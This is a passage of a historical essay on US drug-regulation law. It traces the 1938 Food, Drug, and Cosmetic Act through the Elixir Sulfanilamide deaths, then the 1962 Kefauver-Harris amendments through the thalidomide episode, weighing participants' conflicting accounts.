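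Senator Nelson Aldrich, another of the four leaders, began holding up the food and drug bill in June 1902, the same month the Senate passed the biologics bill. Spooner, who had introduced the biologics bill, helped block the broader one. The Senate passed it only in 1906, by 63 votes to 4, after Aldrich stopped obstructing it. The resulting law banned adulterated and mislabelled food and drugs but did not mention biologics.

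The comparison supports Coleman's emphasis on industry, because some businesses opposed the broader bill, which would have regulated them. The evidence is imperfect, though, because that bill also covered far more products and companies. Still, Wiley campaigned for years without getting a bill past the Senate's leaders, while the vaccine and serum bill, which the same leaders backed, passed in less than three months.

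The deaths mattered even though manufacturers supported the licensing law. Companies had competed with public laboratories since the mid-1890s without obtaining such a law. The deaths made it harder to leave the industry unregulated, and a federal licence was better for the large makers than more public production.

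## Why did the 1933 food and drug bill stall, and what did Elixir Sulfanilamide change?

On 12 June 1933 Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill to replace the food and drug law of 1906. Congress held its final vote on the bill's last successor on 13 June 1938. In the autumn of 1937, while the bill was stuck in the House, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. These deaths are usually credited with pushing the bill through, and they probably helped. But the bill would not have made companies test a medicine before selling it. That rule came from separate bills written after the deaths.

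David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the 1933 bill, recounts its history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. He admits to being "a biased judge" of the result, but he wrote within months of the act's passage and cites the congressional record for most of the votes.

### What the 1906 Act could not reach

Under the 1906 Act, the government could prosecute people who sold adulterated or mislabelled food and drugs, and could seize the goods. The Act did not ban harmful drugs, so a lethal medicine could still be legal if it had the strength its maker claimed and its label was not false.

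False promises of a cure were hard to punish under the 1906 Food and Drugs Act. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act covered only what a label said about a drug's identity (Lehnhard, 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). Congress responded the next year by banning claims of a cure that were "false and fraudulent", so prosecutors had to prove that the seller meant to deceive. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting a tuberculosis claim off the label of a product that began as a horse liniment. A court acquitted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold for diabetes, although a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die.

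The Act did not cover cosmetics, medical devices or advertising. *Commemorating the 80th anniversary* (Junod, 2018), a speech about the law that replaced the Act, describes Crazy Water Crystals, a laxative salt whose owner lost in court at least thirteen times. He then sold the salt in a plain package and made his claims on the radio, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority.

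### Who wrote the "Tugwell Bill"?

The FDA was then part of the Agriculture Department. Early in 1933 the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, went to see Rexford Tugwell, an economist and adviser to President Franklin Roosevelt who had just become assistant secretary of agriculture. They discussed lead arsenate, an insecticide that left a poisonous residue on apples, and Campbell then raised the other faults of the 1906 Act. Junod writes that Campbell left with permission to draft a replacement.

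Work began in late March. The main drafters were Campbell, two of his senior officials, and three department lawyers who handled only food and drug cases. Columbia law professor Milton Handler, former Senate legal adviser Frederick Lee, and Cavers helped from outside. Most of the ideas came from the FDA, so the agency largely wrote the first version of its own new powers.

Opponents called the 1933 bill the "Tugwell Bill". Cavers says that Tugwell settled major policy questions but took no part in the drafting, and that his role was "distinctly that of sponsor rather than author". But Tugwell told the historian Charles Jackson in 1968 that he had taken an active part and that the basic concepts "were all ours". The two accounts are compatible if Tugwell was describing the policy and Cavers the text. Where they conflict, Cavers is the more reliable witness, because Tugwell was recalling events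 from 35 years earlier and misremembered when the bill first went to Congress.

Cavers and Tugwell also disagreed about tactics. The drafters met the drug trade on 27 April and the food trade the next day, but showed them no text. Cavers later thought they should have skipped the 1933 session and circulated a draft, because the secrecy caused lasting suspicion. In Kingdon's terms, he regretted introducing the bill before enough "softening up". Tugwell thought opposition was inevitable, and had wanted the bill to be "as disagreeable as possible" so that its supporters could make concessions later.

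The chairmen of both agriculture committees declined to take the bill. Copeland, a doctor and former New York City health commissioner, agreed to introduce it as S. 1944. He later admitted he had not read all of it.

### Five bills in five years

S. 1944 had four successors, and committees amended each of them repeatedly. One went through ten printed drafts.

| Bill | Introduced | Main changes | What happened |
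|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1944 | June 1933 | Original draft | Hearings in December 1933, then replaced |
| S. 2000 | January 1934 | Expert committees had to approve some of the department's rules | Replaced within weeks |
| S. 2800 | By February 1934 | No government grades for food quality | One hour of discussion in the Senate |
| S. 5 (74th Congress) | January 1935 | Rearranged by type of product | Both chambers passed versions, but the House rejected the final compromise in June 1936 |
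| S. 5 (75th Congress) | January 1937 | New-drug section added and advertising removed in 1938 | Signed on 25 June 1938 |

Almost every member of Congress had a food, drug or cosmetics business, a druggist or a newspaper publisher in their district. At the December 1933 hearings, most of the witnesses came from industry. Many conceded that the old law needed amending but attacked the bill for making the secretary of agriculture a "Czar". Drug companies said it would take away Americans' right to treat themselves. Publishers objected to government grades for food because they feared the grades would make brand names, and therefore brand advertising, less valuable.

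These groups could probably have killed the bill. Cavers explains that they held back because their businesses depended on customers' goodwill, and an outright victory might have suggested that they could not withstand regulation. It would also have left them facing another campaign later. They preferred a weak law that the public would accept as reform, and their lawyers drafted several such bills. Cavers writes that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass. The bill's supporters spent much of the five years trying to stop Congress from passing a law without the provisions they cared about.

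The bill's supporters had little public pressure to help them. *The New York Times* put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers thinks the press mostly ignored the bill because publishers expected it to reduce their advertising income. Roosevelt approved the drafting and sent Congress one message in support, in March 1935, but he was busy with the Depression and, Tugwell told Jackson, "dropped it."

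Much of the publicity came from the FDA. Agencies could not legally spend money on lobbying Congress, but they could show people how an existing law worked. FDA staff put together an exhibit of products that the 1906 Act did not let them remove from sale, and a reporter called it the "American Chamber of Horrors". Besides Banbar, *Part II* of the FDA's online history lists Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman. The exhibit helped to win over national women's organisations, which became the bill's steadiest supporters, but it did not get the bill through Congress. Some of the injuries were gruesome, but they had built up case by case, without a day on which the whole country heard about them.

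Copeland's habit of conciliating the bill's opponents alienated some of its supporters. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer group, said that S. 2000 had "emasculated" the original, and many liberals gave up on the bill. The group also pointed out that Copeland gave health talks on radio programmes sponsored by a yeast company whose advertising the bill would affect. Tugwell thought that Copeland had "no interest whatever in the consumer". Cavers disagreed, arguing that a senator who wanted to sell out the public could have done so easily, and that overwork on the bill shortened the life of Copeland, who died four days after the final vote.

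### Seizures, advertising and apples

By 1935 three disputes were holding up the bill, each with its own lobby.

The dispute over *multiple seizures* concerned the FDA's most effective enforcement tool. When the agency thought a product was dangerous or a gross fraud, it asked courts in many districts to seize stocks at once, which frightened shopkeepers out of selling it. A maker who wanted to contest the seizures had to defend many cases, often far from home. The Proprietary Association, which represented makers of branded medicines, led the campaign to restrict this power. Two of the companies most concerned were the makers of Vicks VapoRub, in North Carolina, and Listerine, in Missouri, and their home-state senators, Josiah Bailey and Bennett Clark, took up their cause.

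Bailey proposed limiting the government to one seizure of a mislabelled product until it had won its case, unless it first showed that the mislabelling made the product "imminently dangerous to health". He also moved drugs that were dangerous when used as directed from the "adulterated" category to the "misbranded" one, where his limit would apply to them. Few branded medicines poisoned people directly. The greater danger was that a sick person would rely on a useless one. Cavers gives the example of a flu epidemic in which sellers flood the market with worthless remedies. The FDA could seize each one only once, and the epidemic would be over before a court ruled. The Senate adopted Bailey's amendments in April 1935 by 44 votes to 29, and passed the bill in May.

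The dispute over advertising was between the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC, which dealt with unfair competition, already had authority over false advertisements, but although it could order an advertiser to stop, it could not punish the original offence. It also lacked the FDA's scientists, and it had often left alone advertisements that repeated claims the FDA had forced off labels. The FTC did not want to share its authority, and the medicine makers preferred it as a regulator. Tugwell said that he and Campbell had offered to let the FTC prosecute the cases if the FDA could judge whether the claims were true, but that this did not satisfy the commissioners.

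This dispute killed the bill in 1936. On 19 June, after forty minutes of debate, the House voted 151 to 27 for a version that left advertising to the FTC. Members of the two chambers could not agree on a compromise, so Copeland hastily wrote one that let the FDA regulate only advertising that affected health. The Senate accepted it. Late the next evening, a member from Tennessee asked the House whether it wanted to hand the job to Tugwell or leave it with the FTC, where one of the commissioners, Ewin Davis, was a former House colleague. Sam Rayburn, the majority leader, replied that in 23 years nobody had lobbied Congress harder on any bill than the FTC's members had on this one. The House rejected the compromise by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died with that Congress.

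The dispute over *court review* began with pesticide residue on apples. The FDA set limits, called tolerances, on the lead and arsenic left on sprayed fruit, but they had no legal force. To win a case, the agency had to convince a jury that a residue too small to see was dangerous. The bill would have made the tolerances binding, so the government would have needed to prove only that the fruit exceeded them. Growers were already alarmed because Tugwell had lowered the tolerance for lead arsenate in the spring of 1933, and Agriculture Secretary Henry Wallace had relaxed it only after they protested.

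Courts normally accept an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The International Apple Association wanted judges to decide the scientific questions for themselves. That change would also have applied to other rules made under the Act, including those unrelated to fruit.

Copeland introduced a new bill in January 1937, again numbered S. 5, and the Senate passed it in March with a milder limit on seizures. Time's *The Senate* reported that the bill did not stiffen the law enough "to satisfy earnest reformers". The House did not act on it that year.

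### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. It came as tablets and powder, and in June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical relative of antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's appearance, flavour and fragrance but did not test whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require such a test. A few animal tests would have shown that it was, and so would a search of the medical journals, which had already reported that the solvent damaged the kidneys.

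Massengill began shipping the raspberry-flavoured medicine in early September. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients were dying. The association's laboratory identified the solvent and warned the public through newspapers and radio. A doctor in New York alerted FDA headquarters on 14 October, and an inspector soon confirmed that eight children and one adult had died. Officials and the public learned of the danger within days of each other, as Birkland's definition of a focusing event requires.

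Massengill had already asked druggists, doctors and salesmen to return the product, but had not told them that it could kill. The FDA made the company send a stronger warning, then assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the product. They went through thousands of order slips and questioned 200 salesmen, one of whom cooperated only after the Texas authorities jailed him. Some doctors hid what they had prescribed. One in South Carolina said that none of his patients had died, but four had, and an inspector found a bottle with the doctor's label on one patient's grave, where the family had placed it by custom.

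The recall recovered all but about six gallons of the elixir. Junod cites estimates that more than 4,000 people would have died if patients had drunk all 240 gallons. Scaling up the deaths from the six unrecovered gallons gives roughly the same number.

The accepted death toll from Elixir Sulfanilamide is 105, the figure in Wax's *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995). The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* lists 71 adults and 34 children. Early counts were too low, and Cavers gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. Lehnhard and Junod give 107.

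The FDA had legal authority for all this because the product was labelled an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol, and it had none. Federal officials made 25 seizures on the ground that the label was false. Both Cavers and Ballentine say that the agency would have had no case if Massengill had called the product a "solution". Their claim may be slightly too strong, since Junod mentions many other labelling violations in the later prosecution, but none of the charges was for selling poison. The company paid a fine of $26,000, the largest under the 1906 Act. Its owner said that he did not feel "any responsibility on our part", and Watkins killed himself.

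### What the waiting bill lacked

Any of the bills since 1933 would have helped with the recall. S. 1944 banned drugs that were dangerous when used as directed on the label, and its successors kept a version of that ban, so the FDA could have seized the medicine for being poisonous. But the agency would still have acted only after the medicine was on sale. Cavers thought it "quite possible that this disaster would have occurred" even if Congress had already passed one of the bills.

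The drafters had deliberately kept to this approach. Cavers calls the FDA a policing organisation, which looked for violations after they happened and left prosecution to the Justice Department. The drafters' job was to give it better laws to enforce in that role. Cavers accepted that licensing would protect people much better if it could be made to work, but he thought Congress would never have passed it, and he doubted that the science was ready. Vaccine makers had needed a federal licence since 1902, but nobody extended that system to ordinary drugs. The only permits in S. 1944 were for emergencies in which bacteria had contaminated a food such as crabmeat or oysters.

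Tugwell's interview leaves some doubt about whether the 1933 bill covered new drugs. Jackson had read that an early draft, or the discussions behind it, included a clause on them. Tugwell remembered a long talk with Campbell about such a clause, and thought the lawyers had found it difficult because it was "sort of pre-natal control". He believed the clause was still in the bill when it reached Congress, but he was not certain. That seems to conflict with Cavers, who says that Copeland introduced the draft unchanged and that the new-drug provisions were added in 1938. The idea was probably discussed in 1933 but left out of the bill.

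Even so, the 1933 bill might have prevented the deaths. A company that faced punishment for selling a dangerous drug would have had more reason to test it. S. 1944 also required makers of drugs like this one to disclose the formula on the label, where a doctor or pharmacist might have recognised the solvent. But S. 2000 later reduced this requirement to a list of active ingredients, which would probably have left out a solvent.

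Campbell responded to the deaths by calling for a comprehensive new law. Historians have since argued that the FDA shaped how the public understood the disaster. Copeland introduced a short bill, S. 3073, in the special session that began in November 1937. It barred anyone from shipping a drug until the secretary of agriculture had found it "not unsafe", unless experts already generally recognised the drug as safe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky followed with a fuller version, H.R. 9341. The Senate passed S. 3073 without debate on 5 May 1938. By then the House committee had put Chapman's text, with minor changes, into S. 5.

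The law's formal title doesn't mention the review of new drugs, though this addition changed the FDA's work more than anything else in the law. The title describes U.S. Congress' *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938) as an act to prohibit interstate trade in "adulterated and misbranded" products "and for other purposes", and drug review is covered only by that last phrase.

### How the new review worked

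A company first had to work out whether its product was a "new drug", meaning one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the uses on its label. A drug that had passed its safety tests still counted as new until people had used it widely enough or for long enough. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 Act were exempt as long as their labels recommended the same uses, and the FDA could remove them only by proving them dangerous.

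For a new drug, the company had to send the secretary of agriculture full reports of its safety tests, the drug's ingredients and composition, a description of how it would make the drug, the proposed label, and samples if asked. In practice the FDA reviewed the applications. After a hearing, the secretary could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate, if they showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe, if the manufacturing was unreliable, or if there was too little information to decide.

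If the secretary did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days and the company could start selling. The secretary could extend the wait to 180 days from filing. The Act thus required premarket review, for which the company had to supply the evidence, rather than the "pre-market approval" that FDA's online history describes. S. 3073 had been stricter, because it required a positive finding from the secretary before a drug could go on sale.

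The secretary could suspend an application that had taken effect if new evidence showed that the drug was dangerous or if the company had made important false statements. A company could appeal a refusal or suspension to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The apple growers were trying to avoid this same standard. The secretary could also exempt drugs that qualified experts were using only for research.

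The Act did not require drugs to be effective. Lehnhard notes that the FDA still considered whether a drug worked when judging its safety, since a risk may be acceptable in a drug that cures a serious disease but not in one that does nothing.

These rules would very probably have stopped the elixir, because Massengill had no safety tests to submit. Congress made the new-drug section effective as soon as the president signed the Act, whereas most other sections took effect a year later.

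### What the disaster did not settle

The older disputes continued after the deaths. In January 1938, three months after the recall, Clarence Lea of California, who chaired the House committee that was holding S. 5, took control of the advertising rules from Copeland by writing special provisions on food, drug and cosmetic advertisements into a separate bill that strengthened the FTC. Chapman and his allies tried to add fines of up to $3,000 for false advertisements, or $5,000 if the product was harmful. Lea replied that the FTC did not want them. The House passed the bill by 107 votes to 10, and the Senate agreed to the final version in March. The FDA did not get the power over advertising that its officials had written into the 1933 draft.

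The apple growers were still fighting too. A petition in the Congressional Record (1938) for 18 January warns that without relief from a federal standard the apple industry of the Northwest "will cease to exist". That spring the growers persuaded a majority of Lea's committee to add a clause to S. 5 that let anyone affected by a regulation sue within 90 days to block it. They could sue in any of more than eighty district courts, and a single judge could stop enforcement of a rule nationwide, perhaps for years.

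Because of this clause, the bill nearly lost the support of the department that had written it. Wallace told Congress that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than passing S. 5 with the clause. He said this after the elixir deaths, even though the bill already contained the new-drug section. Six members of the committee dissented, the Justice Department objected, and even the American Medical Association's journal, which had shown little interest in the bill, attacked the clause. In Cavers's account, apple interests outweighed these arguments, and the House passed the bill on 1 June with the clause unchanged.

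The conference committee rescued the bill by keeping court review in a weaker form, which met much of the department's objection, and by settling the dispute over seizures on terms that Cavers thought harmless. The FDA could make multiple seizures if it had already won a case against the product, or if the secretary had good reason to think that the product was dangerous or its label seriously misleading. The Senate agreed on 10 June and the House three days later, over protests from members with apple growers in their districts. *Food and Drug Legislation in the New Deal* (Jackson, 1970) covers the apple growers' opposition in "Rally Round the Apple", the chapter after the one on Massengill's elixir.

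It is harder to judge how much the deaths sped up the bill. FDA's online history says that public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Ballentine more cautiously says that the disaster hastened a law whose main disputes were mostly settled by 1937, though the fights of 1938 suggest they were not. Junod credits the horror of the deaths but adds that final passage "did not come easily". She also repeats a rumour, found in the papers of the FDA's education officer, Ruth Lamb, that Shirley Temple might play a poisoned child in a film about the elixir. Lamb hinted that somebody had spread the rumour to pressure the Senate.

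The timing fits the usual account that the disaster led Congress to act, since the House had ignored S. 5 throughout 1937 and passed it within eight months of the disaster. But the end of a dispute over advertising could also explain the timing. The bill had failed in 1936 because the FTC claimed authority over advertising. Congress settled that claim in the FTC's favour in March 1938, and Lea's committee sent S. 5 to the full House in April. The votes do not show whether the disaster or the settlement mattered more.

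The evidence for the disaster's effect on the new-drug section is much stronger. The bill had no such section before the deaths, and the Senate passed a version of it as a separate bill, without debate, while members were still fighting over almost everything else. The section therefore did not strictly need S. 5 to become law.

Tugwell, who had left the government by the time of the disaster, told Jackson of its effect on the bill that "maybe it gave it a kick". He thought the 1938 Act was very little improvement on the old law. Cavers had watched the bill lose its advertising powers and several of its labelling rules, but he was more impressed by how much of it had survived.

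## How did thalidomide revive Kefauver's drug bill, and what survived of it?

The 1938 Act did not require a drug to work, and it let a new drug go on sale if the FDA did not act before a deadline. In April 1961 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee introduced a bill, S. 1552, that would have changed both rules, although its main purpose was to make medicines cheaper. President John F. Kennedy signed a version of it on 10 October 1962, three months after most Americans first heard that a sedative called thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. By then Congress had removed the limits on patents that Kefauver had hoped would lower prices.

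### An inquiry into prices

Kefauver had run for vice-president with Adlai Stevenson and led an investigation of organised crime before chairing the Senate's Antitrust and Monopoly Subcommittee. The subcommittee was studying industries where a few large companies could set prices with little competition. It started with steel and turned to prescription drugs in late 1959.

FDA historian John Swann says in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the hearings produced stories of gigantic mark-ups, but also raised matters that surprised people. A former drug company executive said the industry's advertising was bad, but it was worse that some of the products did not work. Swann gives the example of an advertisement for nitroglycerin, a heart medicine, that cited a favourable article about a different form of the drug.

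The hearings embarrassed the FDA too. Henry Welch, one of its senior scientists, edited medical magazines on the side and had refused to tell the deputy commissioner how much they paid him. Kefauver used his subpoena power to find out. Winton Rankin, then assistant to the FDA's commissioner, recalled his astonishment in an interview with the historian Richard McFadyen (National Library of Medicine, *Winton Rankin*, 1974). Rankin said FDA officials knew that companies lied to doctors but had thought doctors too clever to be misled.

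Kefauver wrote S. 1552 mainly to increase competition. A patent normally kept competitors out for 17 years. The bill would have given the owner of a drug patent at most three years of exclusivity, after which the owner would have had to license any qualified manufacturer for an 8% royalty. For a new drug, the three years would have started when the FDA cleared it. For other drugs, they would have started with the patent application, so an owner whose application took more than three years to decide would have had no exclusivity at all. The bill would also have barred patents on modified versions or combinations of existing drugs unless the health secretary found them significantly better as treatments.

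Kefauver also wanted doctors to feel safe prescribing cheaper, unbranded drugs, so his bill required every maker of prescription drugs to hold a federal licence. The government would set a standard generic name for each drug, and labels would have to show that name as well as the brand name. New drugs would have to be effective as well as safe.

### Who thought of the efficacy rule?

By then the FDA had moved to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which was preparing its own drug bill. Theodore Ellenbogen, a lawyer in the department's legislation division, drafted it. In *Theodore Ellenbogen* (National Library of Medicine, 1974), he told McFadyen that the department had been considering new drug rules long before Kefauver proposed any, and that the timing was a coincidence. Secretary Arthur Flemming and the FDA commissioner, George Larrick, described their ideas at Kefauver's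 hearings, although officials were not supposed to discuss proposals publicly until the White House budget office had cleared them. Larrick's statement called for an efficacy requirement. Flemming testified on 3 June 1960, and Kefauver introduced his first drug bill, a forerunner of S. 1552, twelve days later. In Ellenbogen's view, Kefauver "sort of took our proposals and ran with them".

The department's papers support only part of this. On 1 July 1960 Flemming sent the House a draft bill that covered factory inspection, record keeping, manufacturing controls and antibiotics, but not efficacy. A week earlier he had told the budget office that he would decide about efficacy within days. Ellenbogen believed he had not yet drafted anything on it, and he had described the July bill in a memo as a "crash" job. When Kefauver's first bill appeared, the department seems to have had the idea of an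 efficacy rule but had not drafted one.

McFadyen, who had written a dissertation on Kefauver and the drug industry, put the opposite case to Ellenbogen, that Kefauver's investigation had pushed the department into action. Rankin largely agreed. He said the hearings "woke up" the FDA, and there was then a considerable rush to produce an administration bill. He also remembered that before introducing a bill, Kefauver brought his staff to Larrick's office to ask what the commissioner would like in a drug law, and Larrick gave him a list. If Rankin remembered correctly, Kefauver did take up the department's proposals, but at Larrick's invitation.

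Rankin is probably the better witness on this point. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate Kefauver's influence on the FDA, his own agency, and he changed little in his transcript, whereas Ellenbogen rewrote much of his. Rankin admitted that the FDA had not taken Kefauver seriously, because he sat on the wrong committee for drug laws. Its attitude was "Let's humor the gentleman and he'll go away eventually". The agency recommended the efficacy rule over the objections of some of its doctors, who doubted that a government body could judge whether drugs worked. Rankin said nobody there had any idea it would pass.

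### Two bills by the spring of 1962

Ellenbogen wrote most of the opinion of S. 1552 that the department had to give Congress. He found a loophole in the rule on modified drugs. The Patent Office grants patents on chemical compounds, not on medicines as such, so a company's lawyers could avoid the rule by describing some other use for the compound. He also noted that a change to a molecule can produce a great improvement. The department expressed sympathy for the three-year limit but took no side. The President's Council of Economic Advisers liked the aim of the proposal but would not let Ellenbogen quote the council.

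Kefauver's fellow senators were less sympathetic, and by early April 1962 a subcommittee under John McClellan had rejected most of the patent provisions. On 10 April Kennedy wrote to James Eastland of Mississippi, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, urging him to go ahead with the bill and suggesting changes. Wilbur Cohen, the department's assistant secretary for legislation, told McFadyen that he had favoured Kefauver's compulsory licences in principle but did not think there were enough votes for them.

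Kefauver meanwhile lobbied the White House to stop the department from sending the Senate a rival drug bill. The department sent its bill only to the House, where Oren Harris, chairman of the commerce committee, introduced it as H.R. 11581. The covering letter said Harris had requested the text, so it was not formally an administration bill. Ellenbogen called the arrangement unprecedented.

H.R. 11581 was better drafted than S. 1552, as both Ellenbogen and Rankin thought. It required proof of efficacy, ended automatic approval, and gave the makers of existing drugs time to adjust. S. 1552 had no such transition. Read literally, it would have made thousands of drugs illegal until the FDA cleared them again, which Kefauver surely did not intend.

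### The June meeting

In June Eastland tried to break the deadlock by having department officials meet the drug industry's lawyers. He did not invite Kefauver, although Ellenbogen recalls suggesting it. Ellenbogen and a colleague, Jerome Sonosky, met Lloyd Cutler, who represented the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association. Aides to Eastland and to two Republican senators, Everett Dirksen and Roman Hruska, were probably there too. Ellenbogen says the industry was ready to accept a limited law because the hearings had damaged its reputation and it wanted the matter settled. The medicine makers of the 1930s had reasoned similarly.

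The department wanted power to issue binding rules on good manufacturing practice. Cutler's side offered a weaker power, under which a court could reject the department's reading of the law. The industry would also accept an efficacy requirement if companies needed only "substantial evidence", which the bill did not define. Ellenbogen says he agreed to neither offer but thought each was better than nothing.

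When the Judiciary Committee met the following Monday, Kefauver was surprised to find his colleagues working through twelve amendments. Part of his side of the story survives in McFadyen's questions to Ellenbogen. Kefauver asked Sonosky for the department's position, and Sonosky answered that he was there only as a technician, but that Cohen had seen the amendments. Kefauver went out to telephone Cohen, who said he had never heard of them. At noon Senator John Carroll ended the meeting on a point of order, because the committee had no permission to sit while the Senate was in session. Kefauver rushed to the Senate floor to denounce what had happened.

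Accounts differ on how far the department had accepted the amendments. Eastland told the Senate that high officials there supported them, and Sonosky later told McFadyen that the department could "live with" them. Ellenbogen insisted that living with the amendments did not mean agreeing to them, and that the department hoped to get a stronger bill from the House. He said that a flat refusal would have been "stultifying", since some of the amendments improved on existing law. But the department's officials had bargained with the industry, and by these accounts neither of them told the committee that the department objected. Kefauver therefore had good reason to think that the department had gone around him.

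The committee's bill was weaker than H.R. 11581 in several ways. A new drug could still go on sale automatically if the secretary did nothing within 90 days, or 180 if the secretary extended the period. If the FDA had already cleared a drug as safe, its maker would not have to prove that it worked unless the claims on its label changed. The bill no longer contained any patent provisions. But it already included an efficacy requirement a month before most of the public heard of thalidomide.

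### Thalidomide in the United States

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s, and it was soon sold in more than forty countries. It seemed to be a sedative that nobody could overdose on, and doctors also recommended it to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon.

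The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier. She thought the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical research, and returned the application as incomplete before the 60-day limit ran out. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some people who took thalidomide had developed a painful nerve condition. During the Second World War she had studied how drugs pass from mother to foetus, and she asked Merrell for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superior and threatened to go to the commissioner, but the agency backed her.

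Late in 1961 a German paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, and an Australian obstetrician, William McBride, independently linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. The drug came off the German market at once, and Merrell withdrew its American application the following March. Estimates of the number of babies harmed worldwide range from 8,000 to more than 10,000.

Kelsey had kept thalidomide out of American pharmacies, but patients still received it through the 1938 Act's exemption for research drugs. According to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The FDA had assumed that only a few dozen doctors were taking part.

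Counts of the pregnant patients differ, perhaps because doctors did not have to record who received the tablets. Tantibanchachai says there were at least 207, while Swann says there were over 600. Both say that 17 American babies were affected. Tantibanchachai links all 17 to Merrell's patients, but Swann says that in about seven cases the parents had brought the drug in from abroad.

### How the news broke

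The discovery in Europe at first had little effect in Washington. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, had seen affected babies in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. In April 1962 she described them to Kelsey and another FDA doctor, and later to Congress. *The New York Times* and the Associated Press carried reports, but few other journalists followed them up. In July Kefauver and his staff gave *The Washington Post* the story of Kelsey's refusal to clear the drug. The *Post* put it on the front page, and the rest of the press took it up.

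The article fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the birth defects do. The harm had built up over several years, mostly in other countries, and officials and some members of Congress knew about it months before the public did. Only the publicity was sudden, and Kefauver's side chose when to release the story. Kingdon compares policy entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a wave, but Kefauver helped create the opportunity he used. He later said his bill had been losing momentum. The story's heroine was an FDA reviewer, which probably helped the agency's reputation.

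### The President's letter

In August Kennedy warned at a press conference that thalidomide might still be in people's medicine cabinets. The department saw a chance to recover what it had lost in June. Ellenbogen worked late two nights in a row to prepare seven amendments for Kennedy to send to Eastland. Kennedy's covering letter was dated 3 August.

Ellenbogen had drafted six of the seven amendments. The other, on drug advertising, matched one Kefauver planned to offer, and Ellenbogen suspected that Sonosky had slipped it in by arrangement with Kefauver's side. The department had spent two years working on drug bills, so it could send Congress finished legal text less than three weeks after the *Post*'s article appeared.

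New meetings with the industry's lawyers followed, and this time Kefauver's chief economist, John Blair, took part. Cohen and Nicholas Katzenbach, the deputy attorney general, also attended. When the talks stalled, Katzenbach sometimes took Cutler into the next room and came back with a compromise. Kefauver had denounced the committee in June, but in the August debate he repeatedly praised its members for their cooperation.

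The negotiators gave manufacturers of drugs already cleared by the FDA two years to prepare. After that, the FDA could withdraw a drug if there was no substantial evidence that it worked. This task took far longer than planned. Makers of over-the-counter medicines wanted a permanent exemption for products that had never needed clearance. Cohen and Katzenbach refused, but the committee granted it.

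### Where "substantial evidence" came from

In June the industry had proposed the words "substantial evidence" to limit the efficacy rule. Ellenbogen argued against them but privately sympathized somewhat. He worried that if experts disagreed about a drug, a bare requirement of effectiveness would keep it from doctors even after proper trials, and he thought uneasily of the doctors who had laughed at Louis Pasteur. The FDA's deputy commissioner, John Harvey, had no such doubts and told the committee that the agency would demand "clear and convincing" evidence. Ellenbogen "inwardly gasped" because he was sure this would backfire.

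In August Blair proposed a definition that required "well-controlled" investigations. Ellenbogen remarked that a well-controlled study could still be inadequate, for example if it was too small, and Blair eagerly added "adequate". The industry's lawyers replied with a version that kept both words but required only substantial evidence that experts had "fairly and responsibly concluded" that the drug worked. A company could have met that test by showing what experts thought. The department rejected the lawyers' version because it did not define substantial evidence.

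The final definition of "substantial evidence", the industry's phrase, came largely from Kefauver's economist. It defined such evidence as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label says. A company had to run proper studies but did not have to persuade every expert. According to Swann, the rule came to mean randomised, double-blind trials, in which patients are chosen at random to get the drug and neither they nor their doctors know who got it.

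### From the Senate floor to the President's desk

The Senate passed the strengthened bill unanimously on 23 August. The industry was still involved. Ellenbogen and Sonosky had expected to help write Eastland's opening speech, but Eastland's office produced a finished one, so skilfully written that Ellenbogen concluded the industry's lawyers were behind it. Five days after the vote, the industry proposed a list of changes. Ellenbogen wrote "No" in the margin beside one that would have permanently exempted all the drugs the FDA had already cleared. The industry's lawyers had accepted the two-year limit only weeks before.

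Another dispute was over whether doctors must tell patients that a drug was experimental. During the Senate debate, an industry lawyer showed Ellenbogen a substitute for an amendment that would have required this. The substitute only added the words "and the interests of patients" to a clause about record keeping. Ellenbogen angrily told him it was inadequate, but Senators Jacob Javits and John Carroll offered it, and it went into the bill. The House put a real consent requirement into its own version, which it also passed unanimously.

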